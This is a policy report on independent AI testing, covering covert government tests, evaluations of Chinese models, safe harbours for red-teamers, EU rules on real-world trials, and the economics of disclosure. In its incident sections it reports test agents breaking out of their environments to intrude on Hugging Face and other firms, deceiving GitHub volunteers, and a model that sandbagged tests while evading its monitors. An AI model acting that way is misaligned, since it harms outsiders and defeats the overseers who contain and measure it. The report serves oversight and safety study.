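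GAO debated internally whether to release the report. Kevin Walsh, one of its authors, told Cybernews that silence would have been like "putting your head in the sand". GAO normally addresses recommendations to government agencies, so the report makes none, and each company decides for itself what to change. Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, has promised an early hearing on AI safety and may seek stricter testing requirements. A covert test of products already on sale could therefore help bring about a law on testing before release.

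### Models that anyone can download

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds to any input. If Alder publishes its model's weights, an evaluator can download them, run the model on rented computers and ask it anything. Alder can't see the questions, close the evaluator's account or alter the model during the test. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model or remove its safeguards, which would require the developer's agreement if the model were closed. Alder's licence might forbid some of this, but Alder would struggle to detect violations.

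The US government has tested several downloadable Chinese models. Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of the most advanced ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The first evaluation, in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models. In December CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26% of the test's Communist Party talking points in Chinese, compared with 7% in English. CAISI also counted the model's downloads, which are more useful for tracking economic competition than for judging safety.

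CAISI described its methods in more detail when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It ran the model on cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommended. An evaluator working without the developer's help can easily set a model up badly and underestimate it. To check for this, CAISI reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and had committed to its set in advance so that it couldn't pick the ones that gave the result it wanted.

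It combined the scores using a method that comes from marking exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. Then

probability that the model solves the task = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

This is much like Arena's formula, with a task in place of the rival model. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of just under 30 points. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about three-quarters of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93% of the time.

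CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with models that were only two months old. Six of the nine benchmarks show where the difference comes from:

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | computer intrusion | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | software engineering | 44% | 60% | 78% |
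| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | software engineering | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro did almost as well as the American models on the last three benchmarks. It did much worse on the first three, which DeepSeek's own report didn't include. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 questions aren't public, which is a good reason to trust them, but outsiders can't check them, and CAISI built PortBench itself.

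The eight-month estimate also depends on how CAISI weighted the scores. It gave the five fields equal weight, although computer intrusion and abstract reasoning each had only one of the nine benchmarks. As a result, the three benchmarks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst carry half the weight. Other reasonable weights could have produced a shorter gap. CAISI also estimated the model's intrusion score from a sample of the 285 tasks. The figure of about eight months is therefore less exact than it sounds, though none of this suggests that CAISI rigged the result.

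The politics of these evaluations are another reason for caution. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation found that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Customers reach GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 through company servers, where the company can add filters, while people who download a model can run it without any. The difference in danger to the public may be real, but part of it could come from how people use the models rather than from the models themselves.

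However, CAISI has also published results that were awkward for American companies. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, was probably the most capable downloadable model in the world when it came out that June. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier.

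Testers don't always need a Chinese model's weights. CAISI and the British institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 2026, and TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* states that the company released the weights later. The institutes must have had access to the model some other way, perhaps through Moonshot's online service. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, the British institute's 32-step simulated attack, in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't block offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

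### Public reports on Chinese models, private reports on American ones

CAISI has said far less in public about the unreleased American models it tests. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing on leading models. The assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated a month later, 8 July 2026, so the halt apparently didn't cover Chinese models, at least at first.

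There are innocent explanations for this difference. Anyone can download a Chinese open model and repeat the test, so publishing the results reveals no trade secrets and breaks no contract. Developers share unreleased American models voluntarily and in confidence, and describing a fault before the developer has fixed it could help criminals. CAISI also has explicit orders to publish on Chinese models.

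But these explanations are much weaker once an American model is on sale. The British institute published unfavourable results for GPT-6 Astra after its release, and in 2024 the American centre published joint reports with the British institute on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Testers can therefore publish reports on models that developers gave them access to voluntarily. An administration that wants the world to buy American AI has an obvious reason to publicise the weaknesses of Chinese models and keep quiet about those of American ones. The order to publish on Chinese models was also a political choice. Political motives probably explain part of the difference, though nobody outside the government can tell how much.

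Political concerns can also keep a report from being published when the tested companies have cooperated. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes an October 2024 NIST exercise in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems, including Meta's Llama. Company representatives were present, but NIST never published the report. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such studies had been very difficult even under President Biden.

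### Researchers who test without permission

GAO could run its test without worrying much about losing an account. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the test was over. A university researcher who ran the same test might lose a tool that her other work depends on. Companies' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, and automated misuse detection systems can't easily distinguish researchers from criminals.

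A researcher who tests a system without the developer's agreement might face legal trouble. American law makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation and restricts breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. In 2022 the Department of Justice said it would not prosecute people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. It is also unclear whether "security research" includes testing a chatbot for racial bias or dangerous medical advice. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for AI safety research, mainly because it thought companies' control over their platforms, rather than copyright law, held researchers back.

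Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that fear of bans and lawsuits discourages useful research. They want developers to offer two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted rules for reporting faults. A technical safe harbour protects these researchers' accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue does not stop a developer from cutting off their access to the model.

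Criminals claiming to be researchers would not be a serious problem for the legal safe harbour, because a company or court can look at whether someone reported the fault or sold it. Alder would give up very little by promising not to sue honest researchers, since the threat of a lawsuit over its terms of service is unlikely to stop a terrorist.

The technical safe harbour is harder to design because if someone asks Alder's model how to build a bomb, Alder has to act before it can investigate her motives. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and other independent bodies help decide who gets protected access, and giving suspended researchers a fair way to appeal. But if Alder knew in advance which accounts belonged to researchers, it could treat them differently from its customers' accounts, and the test would lose one of its main advantages. A university could solve this by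 keeping the list of researchers itself and confirming a researcher's identity only after Alder had suspended her.

Another worry is that researchers will publish working attacks. In a second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) propose coordinated flaw disclosure, an idea borrowed from software security. A researcher reports a fault privately, the company gets time to repair it, and the researcher then publishes. They recommend a standard report form, so that companies can reproduce the fault. They also recommend disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of faults and protect the researchers who report them, and they want a central body to pass reports to everyone affected. Attacks on one company's model often work on others, so a researcher who told only Alder could leave its competitors' customers exposed.

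AI faults fit this system less well than ordinary software bugs. A programmer can usually repair a bug completely, but Alder may only be able to make an attack on its model harder. If the researcher must wait for a complete repair, she may never publish. If she publishes after a fixed period, the attack may still work, and nobody can recall copies of a model already downloaded. The central body would also hold a large collection of working attacks, which criminals would want to steal.

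Developers have tended to offer rewards for particular faults instead of this broader protection. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single method that defeated GPT-5's safeguards on a set of biological and chemical questions, and Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of its filters. OpenAI chose who could take part and required a non-disclosure agreement. Such schemes pay researchers for valuable work, but the company decides who tests, what they test and what the public learns, so the schemes are closer to the voluntary agreements in earlier sections than to independent research. OpenAI's reward also doesn't protect researchers who find other kinds of fault in GPT-5.

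### Agreed tests and covert tests compared

An evaluator working without the developer may be unable to explain what it observes. In the GAO test, two of the companies removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. A cooperating developer could have checked its records and told GAO what triggered the removal and how long it took.

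Cooperation also helps evaluators find faults they might otherwise miss. According to OpenAI, early access helped CAISI's testers understand how ChatGPT Agent was built. The testers first thought the two flaws they found were useless to an attacker, but further analysis showed how to exploit them. A covert tester who knew less about the product might have given up. A covert tester also cannot examine a closed model before its release, see it with the safeguards off or read the company's records of past incidents.

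A covert tester sees the product that customers get. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that it moderates accounts differently according to risk, and that the paid American accounts GAO used had a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. GAO's result may therefore not apply to every Grok user. SpaceXAI's statement also confirms that a developer can apply different safeguards to different accounts, so an evaluator using an account that the developer set up may not see the same protection as the public. Because safeguards can vary by account, covert testers should use several kinds of account.

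GAO also had no future access to lose, so it had less reason than METR or the British institute to soften an unwelcome finding. But the process was slow. The investigation began in December 2025, the tests took place in the spring, and the public report appeared in November, by which time OpenAI could respond with results from a newer model. A company that wanted to fix a fault before launch would need to invite an evaluator.

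Alder's customers would benefit from both kinds of test. Suppose an evaluator working with Alder reports before launch that its filters stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a covert team later finds they stop only 60% of similar ones. Alder may have weakened its filters after the first test or given the evaluator a better-protected version, or the covert team may have been more skilful. The covert team would have found the discrepancy but would need Alder's records to explain it.

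## People and organisations affected by a test they did not agree to

A test can affect people who have no contract with the developer or the evaluator and may not know about the test. The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules to protect one such group, the people on whom a developer tries out a new system. Those rules did not protect the people affected by tests of hacking ability in 2026 who had no connection with the tests.

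### Trials on real people

The AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, including software that helps employers choose between job applicants. Developers may try such a system on real cases before it goes on sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus, changed the rules for these trials in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act.

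Under Article 60, the developer must send a plan for the trial to the national authority that polices products on the market. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law doesn't allow approval by silence. A trial may last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by six more if it tells the authority why. Inspectors may arrive unannounced. The developer must report any serious incident and either fix the problem immediately or suspend or end the trial.

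The developer also needs the informed consent of the people taking part. The European Commission's *Recital 141* gives the reason, which is that a trial may have consequences for individuals. Under Article 61, the developer must tell participants:

- what the trial is for and what inconvenience it may cause them
- how it will work and how long they will be in it
- that they can refuse, or leave at any time, without giving a reason or suffering for it
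- how to ask for someone to reverse or disregard the system's output
- the trial's registration number and whom to contact

Anyone who leaves can have their personal data deleted immediately and permanently.

The Omnibus extended Article 60 to some products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as toys. It also added Article 60a, which lets countries set up trials for others, such as cars, under the same consent rule. According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*, Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the main duties for systems like recruitment software will apply 16 months later than originally planned. The consent rules therefore apply to a developer's trial well before most of the other rules apply to its finished product.

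### A recruitment tool on trial

Suppose Alder has built a tool that ranks job applicants, and a hospital wants to try it on 400 people who have applied for nursing posts. Alder gets its plan approved and registers the trial. The hospital then asks each applicant for consent, and 300 agree.

Some of the 300 applicants may have agreed because they need the job and think a refusal would look bad. The law forbids the hospital from penalising them for refusing, but they can't check whether it complies. The hospital could have someone outside the hiring team collect the answers. It could also have recruiters read some of the 300 applications without the tool, so that an unranked application doesn't reveal a refusal.

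Suppose the tool ranks one applicant low, the hospital rejects her, and she withdraws from the trial three weeks later. Her withdrawal doesn't affect what the hospital has already done. But Article 60 allows the trial only if people can effectively reverse and disregard the tool's output, which is much easier before the hospital fills the posts. The safest course is for a person to review each rejection without the ranking before it becomes final.

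The trial could also affect the 100 people who refused. If the hospital considers all 400 applicants together, someone who refused may lose an interview to somebody the tool ranked too highly. She isn't a "subject" of the trial, because the Act defines a subject as a person who participates in it (Springlex, *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions*). The hospital could protect her by setting aside a quarter of the interviews for people who refused. Or it could choose its interviewees in the usual way and look at the rankings only afterwards. The second option would protect everyone, but Alder would learn nothing about how recruiters behave when they can see a ranking.

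As an exception, the Act lets police test a system on people without their consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. Neither the test nor its outcome may harm those people, and the police must delete the data about them afterwards. Searching someone's home because of a wrong result would break the rule against harm, so in practice officers would have to run the system in the background and ignore its output. Deletion protects people's privacy, but it may also destroy the records they would need to show that the police had broken that rule. Since these tests are registered in a non-public part of the EU database, most people affected would probably never find out about them.

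### Sandboxes and exit reports

A developer can instead apply to join a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a public authority supervises a company while it develops and tests a system. Joining is voluntary for companies, but Article 57 requires every member state to have a sandbox, alone or with other states, by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline. The developer and the authority agree on a plan, which may include a trial on real people. Articles 60 and 61 are written mainly for trials outside sandboxes. For a trial inside one, the authority and the developer agree on the safeguards.

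At the end, the authority gives the developer an exit report on the activities, the results, and what both sides learned. The developer can use the report as evidence that its product complies with the Act, and regulators must take it "positively into account". The public can read it only if the developer and the authority both explicitly agree.

Alder would therefore have a veto much like those in some of the evaluators' contracts described earlier. If the report showed that its recruitment tool marked down older applicants, Alder could fix the fault and keep the report private, and the people the tool had ranked might never learn why they were rejected. The authority must publish an annual report, or a summary of it, covering incidents and lessons from the sandbox, but this might not identify the product. Companies might not join the sandbox if they expected their early mistakes to become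 public. This is a good reason to keep a report private while the developer makes repairs, but a weak reason to keep it private once the product is on sale.

The sandbox rules are better on compensation. A developer that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith won't be fined for breaking the Act, but it remains liable for any damage the experiment causes to third parties. Article 60 likewise keeps developers liable for damage caused by trials outside sandboxes.

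These rules don't fit the hacking tests of 2026, which had no participants to ask for consent. Separately, Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, but doesn't require them to tell the victim.

### Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was testing its own models on its own systems, so no outside party had agreed to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data and credentials for its messaging platform. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents gained a foothold on an application belonging to another outside party, a customer of the cloud company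 Modal.

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and it had already reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Its staff later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

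OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, notified it, and announced OpenAI's role on 21 July. OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several earlier signs that the company missed or didn't act on. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed agents using the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the attack, and the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how serious this was.

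### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, in which the company found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had agreed to these tests with Irregular, the company that built them. Both companies thought the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between them had left it on.

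In the most serious incident, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The third organisation lost control of an application on the public internet. One of the targets happened to share its name with an invented company in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular's test of an OpenAI model involved the same coincidence, and that Irregular itself uncovered that case.

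Anthropic began its review on 23 July and identified all three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July, though at first it could reach only two of the three organisations. Neither of those two had noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

In a letter to Anthropic, the Democratic congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also asked whether there had been only three. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The company said it had notified all affected parties, but it is unclear whether this included the people whose details were in the databases. Anthropic also later described the damage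 in the most serious incident more fully, saying that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI had its own accident a few days later. From 25 to 28 July it ran hacking exercises 122 times, using models that developers had provided under their usual voluntary arrangements. AISI found that in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios notes that these came from a few connected behaviours.

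The people affected were users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The models invented identities, tried to win over the volunteers who maintain software projects, and sent deceptive emails. AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), concluded that the attempts had failed and caused no known harm. Some volunteers presumably still wasted time on messages from the invented identities.

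AISI itself discovered the activity and contained it within about an hour. By 4 August, when it published its account, it had worked with GitHub to clear up what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had contacted.

This accident is in one way harder to excuse than Anthropic's, because AISI had given the models internet access on purpose and began the exercise four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed what its agents had done to Hugging Face. But AISI responded much faster, and its models did less damage.

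### How long it took to notify outsiders

| Incident | First action against an outsider | Tester recognised it | Outsider notified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 10–11 July | 20 July | by 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three | April, for the earliest | 24 July | 27 July, for the two it could reach |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August or later | more than six months after the incident |
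| AISI and GitHub users | 25 July | about 28 July | by 4 August |

In the two longest cases, almost all of the delay came before the tester knew anything was wrong. A law requiring notice within three days of discovery would hardly have helped the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked in April, because Anthropic notified two of them about three days after it identified the incidents. A requirement to review every hacking test within a week of running it would have helped far more. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from the tests and who was responsible for reading them, and those are probably the more useful questions for a regulator too.

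Quick notices can be wrong. In July Anthropic said its models had believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have made such strong claims so early. But the victim mostly needs to know which systems were entered, when, and what was taken. Alder can send those facts immediately and explain its model's behaviour later.

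Confidentiality agreements might also delay notice to the people affected. OpenAI's agreements with testers treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. If those outputs contained evidence that a model had broken into a dentist's website, an evaluator might feel obliged to ask OpenAI before telling the dentist. Every testing contract could include a sentence allowing the evaluator to warn affected outsiders at once.

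### New rules for evaluators

Anthropic stopped all of its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it first saw signs of the problem, but soon restarted the internal ones. Its pause on external cyber evaluations of unreleased models lasted "several weeks", according to Reuters, and on 31 August it announced that they had resumed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that it also paused some of its riskier training. Pausing the external evaluations was sensible, but outside evaluators could not measure the hacking ability of Anthropic's unreleased models during that time.

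*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what Anthropic now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test environment should have no internet access, and someone should check this before every evaluation. The evaluator should first have the model try to escape under close supervision, and should confirm that the exercise has a solution. The instructions must state which targets are allowed. They should also tell the model not to use the internet, rather than say there is no internet, which may turn out to be false. A monitor must watch each run, stop it if the model goes out of bounds, and alert a person.

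OpenAI's experience suggests that checking whether each task has a solution is important. A model that can't find an answer legitimately has more reason to try other ways of getting one. The test that led to the Hugging Face attack had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their unauthorised message board.

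OpenAI has made similar changes to isolation and monitoring. Staff who receive one of its most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitors knowing about that incident, so they may do less well on the next one. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its own incidents, but a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case. It relied on the model's written reasoning and made the same mistake as the model, treating everything as simulated.

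These changes should make accidents rarer, but Anthropic's published list for evaluators has no rule about notifying or compensating people harmed by one.

### Asking people whom nobody can identify

A volunteer in a study can refuse, but Hugging Face had no chance to, because OpenAI did not know its agents would attack the company and so had no reason to ask. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one. Anthropic could hardly have written to all their owners in advance about something it thought was impossible. If every outsider who might conceivably be affected had to agree first, nobody could test hacking ability. The public would lose the warnings such tests provide, and developers would presumably still build the models.

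Asking everyone is difficult, but that does not excuse an evaluator who can foresee who will be affected. AISI deliberately connected its models to the internet, so it could have predicted that they might contact strangers. GitHub's terms of service forbade what the models did, as the company later confirmed. An evaluator can read such terms beforehand and treat them as a refusal. Even GitHub's permission would not have been enough, because the company can't agree on behalf of its users to let a machine deceive them. AISI could have built a copy of the site and paid people who gave informed consent to play the volunteers. This would have been slower and less realistic, but AISI already builds simulated company networks for its other tests.

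For everyone else, isolation is the best substitute for consent. If a model can't leave the test environment, nobody outside needs to agree to the test. Anthropic believes that a properly closed environment would have prevented the harm in its four incidents, but OpenAI had tested its environment and still failed to contain its agents. As models get better at hacking, it becomes riskier to rely on a single barrier when testing whether they can break out.

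Reviewing exercises before they run can catch mistakes that would defeat isolation. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs caused its first three incidents, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six came from the same exercise, since a faulty exercise can go wrong every time someone runs it. If runs were instead independent and carried the same average risk, a company that ran 50,000 more would have an 88% chance of at least one further break-in. Because the risk is concentrated in faulty exercises, prevention is easier: a reviewer can check each exercise once instead of checking every run. In this case, a one-minute web search for the invented company's name would have found the real one.

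The reviewer shouldn't report to the people waiting for the results. A small panel could include someone from outside the company, such as a security specialist from the kind of organisation a test might harm. Article 60 offers a possible model for the procedure, with a written plan, a reviewer and a deadline. But its rule that silence counts as approval would be risky here, because an overworked panel might approve the most dangerous tests by failing to review them in time.

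### Paying for the damage

Consent also gives people a chance to set terms, which outsiders lose when nobody asks them. Compensation can make up for part of that loss. A small firm that spends 300 hours, at $100 an hour, changing passwords, searching its records and writing to customers has lost $30,000 to somebody else's research, even if nobody misuses its data.

Under ordinary negligence law, the firm would usually have to show that someone had been careless. That would be difficult, because the evidence is in the developer's transcripts and the evaluator's logs. The firm might also have to work out which of them to sue, when the two had misunderstood each other about who was supposed to turn off internet access. It would be simpler and fairer if the firm could claim all its losses from either one, without proving fault, and leave them to divide the cost under their contract.

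A rule like this could discourage testing, particularly by non-profit evaluators that couldn't afford to pay a large claim. Developers could agree to cover their evaluators' liability, and both could buy insurance. An insurer would want to know how well the test environment was sealed, and would presumably charge more if nobody had checked.

The rule should apply to training and internal use as well as to tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had first learned to get round OpenAI's restrictions during training in May and June. If Alder had to pay for accidents in outside evaluations but not for those in its own training runs, it could reduce its legal risk by cancelling the evaluations, without making outsiders any safer.

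## How optional testing and disclosure rules affect risk

Disclosure rules, like liability rules, change what a developer gains by looking for faults in its own product. Economists have studied disclosure rules since the early 1980s, mostly for ordinary products. They have used models to explain when a company will volunteer bad news and why legally forcing it to publish might leave the public knowing less.

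### When silence counts as bad news

Suppose five developers sell similar products. One product will cause its average customer $10 of harm, and the others $20, $30, $40 and $50. Each developer knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost. Customers know the five figures but not which developer has which. The more harm they expect from a product, the less they will pay for it.

If nobody publishes anything, customers expect $30 of harm from every product. The developers whose products cause $10 and $20 of harm would do better to publish. The three developers still silent then average $40, so the one at $30 now wants to publish too. The last two average $45, so the developer at $40 publishes. The developer at $50 can stay silent, but customers can work out its figure anyway.

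Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument in separate papers in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) restate it in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, saying that the best of the silent firms always wants to set itself apart by disclosing. If this worked for AI, governments would hardly need to require disclosure, because customers would assume the worst of any company that published nothing.

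But the argument depends on everyone knowing that each developer has a result to publish. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop early when outsiders aren't sure of this. Now suppose there are 100 developers, twenty at each level of harm, and only half of those at each level have tested their products. The other half don't know their own figures, and customers can't tell them from developers that are hiding their results.

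In this market, tested developers with expected harm of $10, $20 or $30 publish their results, and those at $40 or $50 do not. The 70 silent developers then consist of 50 untested ones, averaging $30, and 20 with bad results, averaging $45. Customers expect about $34 of harm from each. A developer at $40 is therefore better off silent, and customers slightly overestimate the average harm from untested developers.

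More testing would increase disclosure, because developers at $40 would also publish once more than five in six developers had tested. A public list of who had been tested would increase it further. Customers could then identify the 20 developers that had withheld their results, and unravelling would start again among them. Evaluators therefore have a good reason to publish whom they tested and when, even if they keep every result confidential, although a developer that didn't want to be listed could refuse the test.

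An untested developer would also like to prove that it has no result to hide. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor can't certify this, because it can't discover everything a firm knows. A government can discover more, since it can demand documents and make people testify under oath.

### How a duty to publish can discourage testing

A law requiring developers to publish any result they have would stop them from withholding results, but it could also discourage testing. In Matthews and Postlewaite's model (*Quality Testing and Disclosure*, 1985), a seller always tests and discloses if disclosure is voluntary, but might skip testing if it is mandatory.

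A law that requires sellers to disclose test results can discourage testing because it changes what customers infer from silence. Without the law, customers suspect a silent seller of hiding a bad result, so the seller gains little by not testing. If the law is in force and a seller obeys it, silence means the product is untested, so customers treat it as average. A seller that prefers this to risking a bad result can avoid the test.

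Polinsky and Shavell add the cost of testing. Suppose a million people might buy Alder's model, and the values they place on it are spread evenly from $0 to $100. Each copy costs nothing to supply. The model will cause each buyer either $10 or $50 of harm, with equal odds, and only a test can show which. At the most profitable price, Alder earns $20.25 million if customers expect $10 of harm, $12.25 million if they expect $30, and $6.25 million if they expect $50.

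Suppose also that half of all developers would test if they could hide a bad result. Customers would then expect about $37 of harm from a developer that disclosed no test result, and that developer would earn about $10 million.

| Alder's average profit, in $ million | Must publish any result | May stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Without a test | 12.25 | 10.03 |
| With a test, before paying for it | 13.25 | 15.14 |
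| Value of the test to Alder | 1.00 | 5.11 |

If the test costs $3 million, Alder will run it only when it can hide a bad result, so a duty to publish leaves the public with no results. (The figures are consistent if half of developers would have to pay $3 million for the test and the other half $8 million.)

Even so, Polinsky and Shavell's main conclusion is that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. In this example, mandatory disclosure is slightly better because the tests it prevents would have cost an average of $1.5 million per developer, while the resulting improvement in customers' choices would have been worth only about $0.5 million. With cheaper tests or larger harms, voluntary disclosure could be better.

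A law requiring developers both to test and to publish the results prevents them from choosing to stay ignorant. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also require disclosure, but their examples show that real rules are far from perfect. American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test against a flame for 30 minutes, but don't have to check whether the smoke is toxic. A law on AI testing would have the same problem. If it required a week of tests with a certain budget of tokens, Alder could run only those tests, even if a second week would reveal a risk.

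Liability can change these results. If a company must fully compensate every injured customer, even if it was not careless, customers no longer care about the risk, and in Polinsky and Shavell's basic model the two disclosure rules have the same effect. The company still wants to know the risk because it pays for the harm. This supports strict liability for accidents in testing, but the argument assumes the company can pay. A developer whose model helped cause an epidemic would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone, so it would have too little reason to look for that danger.

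Their treatment of negligence also leaves out the legal risk, discussed earlier, of having a written warning on file. They assume that a firm decides how careful to be before learning the test result, so testing looks more attractive in their model than it would to Alder's lawyers.

### Why a less detailed test can attract more developers

If testing stays optional, an evaluator may learn more by designing a test that developers are willing to take. Rosar and Schulte (2010), in *Imperfect private information and the design of information-generating mechanisms*, give the example of a software producer that isn't sure how secure its product is and can refuse to let anyone inspect its code. Refusing looks bad, but the producer may still prefer the fairly steady sales that follow a refusal to the risk of very high or very low sales after an inspection.

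Suppose Alder thinks its model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Its benefit from a good reputation is 100 times the square root of the probability that customers assign to "safe", so falling from 20% to nothing hurts it much more than falling from 100% to 80%. If Alder refuses the test, customers put the probability at 36%, which gives it a benefit of 60. Compare three tests it might be offered:

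| Option | Alder's average benefit |
|---|---|
| Refuse any test | 60.0 |
| Perfect test | 50.0 |
| Test that fails one safe model in five and never passes an unsafe one | 64.5 |
| Test that passes one unsafe model in five and never fails a safe one | 54.8 |

Alder refuses the perfect test because a failure would destroy its reputation. It accepts the test that sometimes fails safe models, because after a failure customers would still think there is a one in six chance that the model is safe. Alder doesn't want the test that sometimes passes unsafe models, even though it makes errors just as often, because a failure would still prove the model unsafe.

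*Test design under voluntary participation* (Rosar, 2017) shows that, for a large class of preferences, the most informative test for the evaluator has only two results and never passes a bad product. This test gives a developer some protection from a bad result, and the public can rely on a good one.

Nobody can yet guarantee that an AI test will never pass a dangerous model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. If a model can fail a test of its abilities on purpose, the test may give the false reassurance that Rosar's ideal test rules out.

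In 2018, Rick Harbaugh and Eric Rasmusen studied a related problem, in which exact grades discourage middling candidates from taking part. Suppose developers' true safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and taking a test is as bad for a developer as losing 40 points of reputation. If the evaluator publishes exact scores, only developers above 80 take part. A developer at 70 would end up with 30 after subtracting the 40 points, but would get 40 by staying out, because the public assigns untested developers their average score.

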